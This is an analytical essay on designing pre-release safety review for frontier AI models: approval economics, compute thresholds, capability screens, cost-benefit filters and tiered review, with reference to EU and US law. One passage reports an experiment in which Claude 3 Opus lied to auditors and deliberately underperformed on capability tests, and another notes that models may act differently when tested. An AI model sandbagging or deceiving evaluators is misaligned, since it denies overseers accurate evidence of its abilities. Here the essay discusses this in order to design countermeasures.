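In Carpenter and Ting's game-theoretic model, a company knows more than the regulator about its product's quality. The company can run up to two tests, whose results everyone sees, and may submit or withdraw the product along the way. The regulator sets a higher standard than the company would, which keeps the worst products from being submitted. But it cannot reliably tell a product that just meets its standard from one that falls just short, so it sometimes approves the weaker one and sometimes refuses the better one. A veto is therefore most effective against clearly bad products, and errors are concentrated among products close to the standard.

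The game also gives regulators a reason to scrutinize quick applications from large companies. Further tests are cheap for a large company, so the regulator expects it to keep testing if it has doubts, and tends to trust an early application. This trust leads the regulator to approve some weak products. But if a large company still has not applied after long development, it probably had disappointing results, so the regulator becomes warier and makes fewer false clearances.

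Carpenter and Ting tested this on FDA approvals, using later label warnings and withdrawals in other rich countries as signs of a false approval. They found consistent support for the prediction about long development and mixed support for the one about quick applications. They also tentatively linked faster approval to fewer false approvals, but the link was statistically significant on only one of their two measures.

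Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a regulator that can always demand more evidence. The company pays for the research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. Each result raises or lowers everyone's confidence in the product. The regulator approves when confidence reaches an upper limit, and the company gives up when it falls to a lower one. Because the regulator does not pay for the research, it keeps asking for more. The company foresees this and gives up sooner after bad results, so some good products never reach approval.

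The regulator can do better by committing in advance to a fixed standard, ideally one somewhat lower than it would otherwise end up applying. It accepts slightly weaker evidence for approval, and in return companies keep testing products they would have abandoned. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides prefer this to a regulator that cannot commit. However, the gain comes from fewer false alarms rather than better detection.

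In the American review, a developer that does not know how much evidence will be enough is in much the same position as the company facing a regulator that keeps asking for more. It would help if officials published how strong the evidence has to be, and they could do so while keeping the test prompts secret.

Another of Henry and Ottaviani's results is less safe to apply to AI. They find that when research is costly enough, society does better if the company can make only a single take-it-or-leave-it request, which the evaluator must approve or refuse on the evidence offered. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $20 billion. An evaluator forced to decide at once would approve any model it considered more than about 95% likely to be safe, so a developer whose model starts with a 98% chance of being safe would submit it without further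 testing. Henry and Ottaviani also have in mind the early days of drug regulation, when doctors and patients could decline a drug if the evidence did not convince them, whereas people who might die in an epidemic started with the help of an AI model cannot decline its release.

### How drug researchers weigh the two errors

Drug trials already use a numerical trade-off between passing ineffective drugs and failing effective ones. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug, and companies usually enroll enough patients for about an 80% chance of passing an effective one. The 2.5% limit is the same for mild and fatal illnesses.

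Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit instead of using the conventional one. They used US data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm each error would do, then chose the limit that would minimize expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which means the usual limit is too lax for that disease. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) also gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

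"Cost" here means damage to patients' health, including the patients in the trial. The calculation also includes the people who will later take the drug, so a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000. By the same reasoning, one standard for every AI model will probably be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from a limit the regulator already uses to the costs that would make it the right one. The formula above can do the same for the 30-day limit on the American review. If the invented figures for test speed and daily cost were right, and every day of review delayed the release, 30 days would be the best length for a model with an expected harm of about $2 billion, such as a 2% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. Officials may think this figure too high or too low, but expected harm is the right thing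 for them to debate.

The drug calculation has better data than one for AI would, and its risks and benefits fall on the same people. A patient with pancreatic cancer bears the risk of a useless drug and also stands to gain from a good one, so it is reasonable to let that patient accept a high chance that the drug won't work. With AI, the customers who gain from an early release may be entirely different people from those a dangerous model would hurt, and adding up their gains and losses in dollars hides that difference.

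### Where the calculation breaks down for AI

Nobody knows the chance that a given frontier model is dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell refer to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known odds from events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. Experts could easily disagree over whether the chance of danger in the example is 0.2%, 2% or 20%, and the best length of review depends heavily on which figure is used. If the chance is 20% instead of 2%, the best review lasts 37 days. If it is 0.2%, the expected harm is only $40 million, the first day of testing reduces that harm by less than the day costs, and the formula gives no review at all.

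More testing does not remove the problem, because the amount of testing required depends on the same unknown. Kaur considers a regulator that thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and an unsafe model would fail on one prompt in 100, it needs 915 prompts without a failure before it can approve the model. If it starts from a 2% chance, it needs only about 142 by Kaur's formula. For failures that occur once in 10,000 prompts, it would need more than 92,000 if it started from even odds.

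Researchers can test a recommendation by varying the estimates behind it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares releasing a model to the public immediately with releasing it to defenders first, using estimates from a panel of language models and varying them in simulation. It finds that releasing to defenders first is the better choice across the range of costs it examines, but a simulation cannot correct for a panel whose estimates are all wrong in the same direction. Developers also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists making their criteria comparable as an unsolved problem.

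Testing can miss harms that nobody anticipated. Carpenter and Ezell describe the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Their example is the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, has the same weakness, because testers look for the dangers they have thought of. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

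The formula can account for a blind spot of this kind. Suppose the tests can never detect a fifth of the dangers, however long they run. Each day of testing then finds less, so the best length of the review falls from 14 days to about 12, even as the share of dangers that get through rises from 25% to 45%. Different kinds of tests, monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw the model would help more with unknown dangers than running the same tests for longer. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a frightening scenario doesn't justify the strictest possible rule merely because somebody can imagine it.

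A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. By contrast, Merck could take Vioxx off the market, and Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours. The argument that false clearances correct themselves is therefore weaker for models with published weights. If being able to withdraw a model would cut the harm to a tenth, the same model might warrant a 14-day review when its developer runs it and a 37-day review when the weights are to be published.

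Waiting before an irreversible release can also have benefits of its own. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of open weights, a longer wait raises the chance that selected defenders put a model to use before everyone else gets it. But the calculation also subtracts harm that builds up before release, so withholding the weights does not prevent all harm. The simple formula leaves out both effects, because it counts every day of waiting as a loss unless testers find something and assumes that no harm can occur until the model is released.

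## Filtering out clearly safe models before review

A full safety review is wasted on a model that could not do serious harm. A regulator can avoid such reviews with an early filter, a cheap check that decides which models enter review. Clearing a model at this stage saves the entire cost of reviewing it. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model is a serious mistake, however, because no official will look at it again before its release.

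### What "clearly safe" has to mean

A model may be harmless because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards keep users from reaching one it has. An early filter should clear only models that lack the ability. Users can't extract useful information about growing viruses from a model that doesn't contain it. If a model contains the information but normally refuses to give it, the public is safe only while the refusals hold. Testing whether they hold takes expert attackers and days of work. That testing is a large part of what a full review is for, and a quick filter can't replace it.

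Safeguards are also easier to lose than abilities. Even well-tested safeguards can fail, as Claude Fable 5's did, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on the most capable models, but a developer may argue that its model should be exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) bar developers from using safeguards, whether planned or already in place, to justify an exemption. Safeguards count later, as part of how the developer manages the risk.

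California legislators wrote a similar rule into early drafts of SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's duties if it could give reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to make weapons that could kill many people. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further).

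A standard this strict would filter out few of the leading developers' newest models, some of which are already good enough at hacking to worry governments. The savings have to come from specialised models and those some way behind the frontier. The filter's value therefore depends on how many of these models would otherwise go through review.

### Compute thresholds

Most existing rules filter models by training compute. The developer adds up the floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, used in training, and the rule covers the model if the total exceeds a set threshold. For many large language models, the total roughly equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25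 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts but can test a model only after it exists. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that compute correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type, and that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Data centre operators may also be able to check a developer's compute figure.

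But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested around the time of his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise against relying on compute alone. Models for text, images and video need very different amounts, and the total doesn't show how people will use the model. The group thinks that if regulators use compute at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first screen to pick out developers for closer scrutiny.

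The same report is more critical of thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, built a hugely influential model, while a giant company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. This adds to the doubts about using the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York to find dangerous models.

### Why a fixed threshold decays

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so dangerous models start to appear below a fixed compute threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a given amount of compute, so ordinary models start to appear above it. *Certified Safe* points out that the regulator should therefore lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, but also raise it to keep its workload manageable.

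In 2024, *Certified Safe* illustrated the problem with a forecast from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a study by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Training a model with the abilities implied by 10^26 FLOP cost more than $150 million at the time. The study forecast that this cost would fall to $1 million by 2028, or by a factor of about 3.5 each year, and to less than $100,000 before 2030.

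Judging by more recent figures, this was, if anything, too slow. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the lowest rate, better algorithms alone would cut the cost 150-fold by late 2028, and cheaper chips would bring that forward to about late 2027. At the highest rate, the same 150-fold cut would have taken about 15 months and been complete by mid-2025.

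The width of that range makes it hard to set a threshold. To keep covering the same abilities after two years, a regulator would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 10^25 at the lowest rate and to about 3 × 10^22 at the highest. The latter is below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, a level typical for a model with only a billion parameters. At the highest rate, the threshold would soon cover almost every language model on sale and would filter out almost nothing.

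The cost of crossing a fixed threshold also falls, though less quickly. *Certified Safe* reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $150 million in 2024 would therefore cost less than $40 million in 2028, which many more companies could afford. The compute used at the frontier is also growing. CNAS projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could be using 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 needed, so a threshold near GPT-4's level would eventually cover models that nobody regards as advanced.

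The Commission has the power to revise the compute threshold. But to know where to set it, a regulator needs capability tests that show what models trained with different amounts of compute can do. Bommasani and Singer's group therefore want regulators to be able to replace compute as the measure altogether. According to *The Closing Window*, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

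### Abilities that training compute leaves out

Many models now reason at length before they answer, and often do better the longer they reason. This reasoning uses compute at run time, after training is over. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty based on run-time compute. It also lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer can reach frontier ability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of compute at run time.

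One proposed remedy is to combine the two kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it calls imperfect:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

If the score weights training and run-time compute equally, a model trained with a tenth of the compute gets the same score if it uses ten times as much at run time. This is a problem for an early filter because the developer can raise run-time compute after release, and so can anyone who runs a copy of the model. A regulator could score each model at the highest plausible setting, but it would have to guess how much run-time compute customers will be willing to pay for in a year.

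Distillation opens another gap. The developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's output, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A student might therefore have much of the ability of a 10^26 model and still count as only 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. There is a fair case for excluding the teacher's training compute, since counting it would put many small, harmless students over the threshold. But the exclusion makes a low total weak evidence of safety when the teacher was dangerous.

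Fine-tuning by other companies is the way to make a cleared model dangerous with the least compute. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, and it concedes that few modifications currently do. A company could therefore add a dangerous skill to a cleared model with about a thirtieth of the compute that would normally trigger new duties. SB 1047's drafters addressed this from the start by asking what a model could do after fine-tuning.

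### A presumption that the developer can rebut

The EU lets developers contest its compute threshold, which burdens safe models less than a flat rule would. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed the most advanced models. Their developers have extra duties to assess and reduce risks unless they can persuade the European Commission that the presumption is wrong.

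Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the total to within 30% before the main training run begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be long before training ends. It can include its case for an exemption in the notification. The case should contain the model's benchmark results, or a forecast of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's design and training method.

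The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission asks whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before refusing, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the developer respond. The extra duties apply in the meantime, so filing a hopeless case does not delay them. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end, but the developer must return to the Commission if the facts change substantially or its evidence turns out to be wrong.

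Much of this would suit an approval regulator, although the AI Act has no approval gate for these models. The developer knows most about the model, so it makes sense for it to produce the evidence. The drawback is that a developer cannot be sure in advance what evidence will be enough. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), calls the criteria for rebuttal qualitative and discretionary.

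The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The grounds include the model's benchmark results and its reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models it has overlooked. This power to designate matters more as the threshold becomes outdated. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

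The weak point for safety is the comparison with "the most advanced models", a level the Commission expects to rise over time. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent in 2026 could help just as much in 2028, when it might no longer count as advanced. A rising standard is reasonable for dangers that defenders learn to handle, as when software companies repair the flaws that last year's models could find. For dangers that stay the same, a filter needs a fixed description of the ability it is meant to exclude.

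### Short tests for dangerous abilities

The American review selects its models with a capability screen, which tests directly for the dangerous ability. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain that the June order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting White House and other security officials.

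This kind of screen does not become less reliable over time the way a compute threshold does, because officials test hacking ability directly, even if it comes from a clever algorithm, distillation or long reasoning. But this benchmark covers only one danger, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at virology would pass. A filter for a general safety review would need a short test for every serious danger the review covers, and should flag a model that appears dangerous on any one of them.

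Only the test questions have to stay secret. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggested that the NSA build a private test and let anyone submit a model to it. Developers could then learn early whether a model is likely to face review.

When a short test is used to predict the result of a full evaluation, chance is the easiest source of error to control. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can solve half of a large set of hacking tasks, and the short test uses 100 of them, picked at random. If the regulator clears only models that solve fewer than 35, a model that just reaches the danger level has about one chance in 1,000 of being cleared by chance. A filter does not need a precise score, so a wide margin can make up for a small number of tasks.

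It is harder to know whether the short test draws out everything the model can do. A full evaluation gives the model tools, plenty of time and expert help, any of which may turn a failure into a success. *Certified Safe* also notes that some abilities have appeared in sudden jumps as models grew, so a forecast from an earlier version may miss one. Bommasani and Singer's group wrote in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. A regulator should therefore check for itself how well the short test predicts the results of the full one, by giving both to the same models. It should repeat the comparison as models change, because most benchmarks become too easy to be informative within a few years.

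A model may also score low on purpose. In an experiment that *Certified Safe* cites, Järviniemi and Hubinger made Claude 3 Opus the AI assistant at a simulated company. The model lied to auditors and, in capability tests, pretended to be less able than it was. The experiment used one model from 2024 in an artificial setting, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real screening, but it does show that a low score can have a cause other than low ability.

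*Certified Safe* compares cheating by developers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that lowered emissions only during laboratory tests. Inspectors could have exposed the devices by measuring emissions on the road. AI reviewers can similarly make the test look like ordinary work, or fine-tune a copy of the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises sharply. Fine-tuning also shows what a customer or thief could do with the model. Both precautions raise the cost of a screen meant to be cheap, but they still cost far less than a full review.

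### Developers' declarations and fast tracks

The cheapest filter is to rely on the developer's own assessment, as SB 1047's limited duty exemption did. The developer decided whether its model qualified, which it could do before training, and explained its reasons in a certificate submitted to a new state office under penalty of perjury. A developer that was wrong in good faith still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it had met the bill's other duties.

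The arrangement would have cost the state very little, and the threat of perjury charges gives the signer a personal reason to be careful. Its weakness was that the declaration came before training, when the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Sudden jumps in ability would make even honest forecasts wrong. A declaration is more useful after training, when the developer can attach results from tests that an official could repeat.

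The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a narrower exemption in its 2024 model legislation. Its fast track was for AI systems that use a lot of compute but pose no major security risk, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and recommendation engines. Developers would fill in a short form instead of going through the full licensing process. The European guidelines reach a similar result through their definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather, even if their training took 10^24 FLOP.

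An official can judge a system's purpose quickly, so checking purpose is a good way to remove obvious false alarms. However, a narrow purpose is a sign of safety only if the purpose is harmless. A model that only designs proteins is as narrow as a chess program but might be much more dangerous. A fast track should therefore list the harmless purposes and leave everything else to the other filters.

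Declarations also fail if developers don't make them. Bommasani and Singer's group point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and their report warns that such a rule may achieve little because of widespread "null compliance". If every developer above a low compute threshold had to file something, even if only a claim of exemption, the regulator would at least know what each developer claims.

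Penalties have to be large to deter false declarations. The five-day delay discussed earlier would cost a leading developer about $89 million in sales. If a false declaration avoided that delay and the regulator discovered one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $890 million to deter a developer that considered only money. Random checks would raise the chance of discovery and allow a smaller fine.

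### What a filter saves and what it lets through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 models are submitted for release in a year and four are dangerous. A filter flags 95% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it sends 3.8 dangerous models and 19.6 safe ones to full review. That is about 23 models, 88% fewer than if every model were fully reviewed. The filter misses an average of 0.2 dangerous models a year, or one every five years.

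If a full review costs $5 million, reviewing all 200 models costs $1 billion and reviewing only the flagged ones costs $117 million, so the filter saves $883 million. Even if the short test cost $50,000 a model, it would reduce the savings by only $10 million.

The harm is a little smaller than the 0.2 missed models suggest, because full review is imperfect too. If it catches 90% of dangerous models, it would have caught 0.18 of the 0.2. The filter is worth having as long as the saving exceeds the harm from those extra releases:

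break-even harm = (reviews avoided × cost of a review) ÷ (dangerous models missed × share that review would have caught)

Dividing $883 million by 0.18 gives about $4.9 billion for each dangerous model. If such a model would do less damage than that on average, the filter saves more than it costs, but if it would do more, the country is better off reviewing every model.

The regulator can also make the filter more cautious. Suppose a lower threshold for review flags 99% of dangerous models but also 30% of safe ones. The table shows the cost of reviews plus the expected harm from dangerous models that are released.

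| Policy (invented numbers) | Reviews a year | Dangerous models released | Total cost if each does $1 billion of harm | If each does $5 billion | If each does $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 0.40 | $1.40 billion | $3.00 billion | $9.00 billion |
| Filter flags 95% of dangerous, 10% of safe | 23 | 0.58 | $0.70 billion | $3.02 billion | $11.72 billion |
| Filter flags 99% of dangerous, 30% of safe | 63 | 0.44 | $0.75 billion | $2.49 billion | $9.03 billion |

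The cautious filter leads to nearly three times as many reviews as the other filter, but it is the best policy when the harm is between about $1.4 billion and $19 billion. A regulator that judged filters by how many models they cleared would choose the less cautious one. At $20 billion, the harm assumed earlier to calculate the best review length, even the cautious filter does slightly worse than reviewing every model.

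The comparison changes if the regulator is short of skilled testers, as it probably would be. With 23 models to review instead of 200, it could spend $10 million on each and still pay only $234 million. If the extra attention raised the share of dangerous models that a review catches from 90% to more than about 95%, filtering first would let fewer dangerous models out than reviewing all 200 at the old standard, as well as saving money.

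All of this depends on the filter catching 95%. If developers learned to design models that evade it and the figure fell to 80%, the break-even harm would drop from $4.9 billion to about $1.2 billion. It also matters which models the filter misses. A model that hides its abilities from a short test might also have passed a full review, in which case the filter added no harm. But a filter that tests only for hacking would miss biological dangers that a full review could easily have found.

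The regulator can measure the miss rate more practically by running the filter on models that testers have deliberately made dangerous, as Kaur recommends for full reviews. To be 95% confident that the filter catches at least 95% of such models, the regulator would need to see it flag 59 in a row. Spot checks alone are not enough, because in the example only one cleared model in 883 is dangerous. Full reviews of 20 cleared models would cost $100 million and have about a 2% chance of finding a dangerous one.

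## Matching the depth of review to the risk

An early filter only separates models that need review from those that don't. The models that need review may still pose very different risks. One may be slightly better at hacking than last year's products, while another can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Under proportionate review, the regulator examines riskier models and riskier intended releases in more depth, so it might spend a week on the first model and more than a month on the second.

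Lawmakers often confuse matching review to risk with relief for small firms, which lowers costs for developers that can't easily pay them. Small firms usually have less capable models, so the two approaches often give the same result, but they give opposite results when a small firm builds something dangerous.

### What tiers save and what a mistake costs

The formula for the best review length shows why reviewing every model for the same length of time is wasteful. The table uses the same invented figures as before, in which each day of review costs $10 million in delay and catches roughly a tenth of the remaining dangers.

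| Expected harm without review | Models a year | Best length of review |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 12 | 7 days |
| $400 million | 6 | 14 days |
| $4 billion | 2 | 37 days |

If the regulator gave all 20 models the same review, the best length would be about 18.6 days each, or 371 days of delay in total. Using three tiers of review cuts the total to about 240 days and saves $1.3 billion. The remaining expected harm is $2 billion either way, because the regulator moves testing days from models where testing finds little to models where it finds more.

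The savings from tiered review depend on putting models in the right tier. If one of the two most dangerous models gets a seven-day review, the expected harm remaining after review rises from $100 million to $2 billion, while the shorter wait saves only $300 million. That mistake costs more than the tiers save in a year. The opposite mistake, a 37-day review for a model that needed seven, wastes about $200 million. A regulator unsure of a model's tier should therefore choose the higher one.

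### The three classes of medical device

The United States has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976. Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages. Their makers must register with the FDA and follow rules on manufacturing and labelling, but nearly all can start selling without a review. Class II covers products such as powered wheelchairs. Their makers usually have to meet extra standards for that type of device and show the FDA that it is equivalent to one already on sale. Class III covers devices that keep people alive, such as pacemakers, or that could do serious harm if they failed. Their makers must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. About one device in ten is in Class III.

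A new type of medical device automatically starts in Class III, even if it looks harmless. Its maker has to ask the FDA to move it to a lower class, so the party that knows the most about the product has to make the case. This process burdened makers of harmless new devices, and in 1997 Congress created a quicker way to move such devices to a lower class.

The class also depends on what the maker says the device is for. This is reasonable because the same tool can be safe for one job and dangerous for another. But a maker can claim a modest use to get a lighter review, and doctors may then use the device for something riskier. A developer could get a lighter review in the same way by describing its model as a coding assistant.

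### What a tier can depend on

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to be clear about what a rule should achieve before they choose its threshold. Their advice implies that different duties can need different thresholds. The number of users is a sensible threshold for incident reporting, because a widely used model will have more incidents. But it is a poor guide to how long officials should test for biological dangers, because one determined user is enough to cause serious harm.

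A model's capabilities are the best guide to the most harm it could do. Its most dangerous capability should determine its review tier, rather than its average test result. A developer that knows the cut-off can aim to score just below it, for instance by testing the model without the tools that would raise its score. Keeping the test questions secret and testing fine-tuned copies of the model make this harder.

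A model's novelty mainly indicates how much reviewers don't know about it. An unfamiliar design may be safe, but tests made for older models are more likely to miss what it can do. A developer can disguise a large change as several small updates, so the regulator has to add up all the changes since the last full review.

The form of release determines who can reach a dangerous ability and whether the developer can take it back. Internal use exposes the ability to the fewest people. Paid access exposes it to many more, but the developer can watch for misuse, which it can't do once the weights are public.

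European law partly takes the opposite approach. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, the EU's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

Developers can game this criterion by getting approval for a narrow release and then widening it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, leaves a similar loophole. Giving outsiders a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer might call a large preview an evaluation. The bill is stricter about releasing weights, which it treats as a substantial modification that requires a new public report on the model's risks.

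Safeguards can reduce the chance that a dangerous ability reaches the wrong person, provided the developer keeps control of the model. Good safeguards should improve a model's chance of approval, but they should not shorten the review, because the review has to test them. Developers can tune safeguards to the prompts that testers use, or loosen them after approval when customers complain about false alarms. To address changes after approval, Brundage proposes that an audit list the conditions on which its findings depend, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds.

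A developer's size is a good guide to what it can afford but a weak guide to how dangerous its models are. For example, an early version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate applied its heavier duties to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, but exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. A stolen model would be no less dangerous because it came from a university. Companies can also stay under a size limit by splitting themselves up or delaying sales.

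### Tiers by size in the FRONTIER Act and the EU Code

The July FRONTIER bill has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The table lists the main duties.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
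| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; regularly send officials a summary of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

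The verification organisation reviews developers more often and in more depth than the annual auditor does. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the verification organisation judges whether that framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Under the bill, this means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls the bill a "risk-based" framework whose requirements depend on the developer's size. Size and risk overlap at present, since the most capable models cost billions to build. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, gave a different reason, which was relief for smaller innovators. He said the bill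 would let them spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape".

The bill counts a developer together with its affiliates, so a company can't avoid a higher tier by moving its research into a subsidiary. It also considers development spending, which is a better sign of capability than revenue. But a developer must exceed both the spending and revenue limits to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need neither an annual audit nor a safety framework.

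The bill is still better in this respect than the earlier discussion draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws applied a revenue test only to large developers. The draft's rules would therefore not have applied to a laboratory with no sales.

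None of the three tiers requires approval before a release, and they apply to companies rather than individual models. A very large developer's weakest frontier model is therefore subject to the same rules as its strongest, although the verification organisation can report more often when it sees greater risk. An approval regulator could use the bill's size thresholds to decide who pays for an annual audit, but it would need another way to decide how deeply to test each model.

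The EU's Code of Practice allows smaller companies lighter reporting duties but still requires them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. The lighter duties can apply to small and medium-sized companies, which generally have fewer than 250 staff, and to somewhat larger ones with up to about 750. These companies can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with some evaluations. This is sensible because lighter reporting and help from the AI Office don't make it easier for a dangerous model to be released.

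### How much reviewers take on trust

A deeper review can involve more independent checking as well as more days of testing. Brundage describes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how far auditors rely on what a company tells them. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they check more for themselves and look at the whole organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

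Brundage recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second level, which requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on company statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A law that required them now would either stop every release or push auditors to certify claims they could not verify.

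The levels suit proportionate review because they grade the evidence itself. A regulator could accept a developer's own test results for a low-risk model but insist on checking the originals for a high-risk one. The levels are harder to use for deciding what each model requires, because Brundage defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. A model could drop out of the baseline because its rivals had improved, even if it was no less dangerous.

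### A sample scheme and three hard cases

The scheme below shows how these criteria could work together. It applies to models that an early filter has sent to review and uses the three review lengths from the invented example.

| Tier | What the model can do | Evidence required | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Gives only minor help with anything that could cause mass harm | The developer's test results, some of which officials repeat | 7 days |
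| Standard | Gives a trained expert substantial help in at least one dangerous field | Full tests by outsiders, including on a fine-tuned copy, and attacks on the safeguards | 14 days |
| Deep | Gives a novice substantial help, or can work alone in ways that its developer might fail to control | The standard evidence, plus trials with human novices, access to training records and a security inspection | 37 days |

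A model's capability sets its starting review tier. Publishing the weights moves it up one tier. An unfamiliar design also moves it up one tier until reviewers understand the design. A model that only a closed group will use stays in its tier but skips tests that matter only for public release. The developer's size affects who pays for the review.

Suppose a company of 40 people trains a model on genetic data using 10^24 operations, and tests show that it could help a novice make a virus more dangerous. The July FRONTIER bill would not cover the model, because its training used a hundredth of the bill's computing threshold and it may also be too specialised to count as general-purpose. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would not apply either, because it covers only frontier developers.

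In the sample scheme, the model goes straight to deep review. This could bankrupt the company if it costs $5 million, the amount assumed earlier for a full review. In that case, the government should keep the tests but pay for the testers or lend the company computing power, much as the EU offers help to small firms. The company could also offer the model only to approved laboratories. Reviewers could then skip testing for attacks by anonymous users and concentrate on who gets access and how well the company protects the weights.

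Another developer has a model just below the top tier: it gives experts substantial help and novices nearly as much as the top tier requires. The model would get a standard review if it were sold as an online service, but it gets a deep review because its weights will be published. Reviewers should consider what it might do after outsiders have fine-tuned it for a year.

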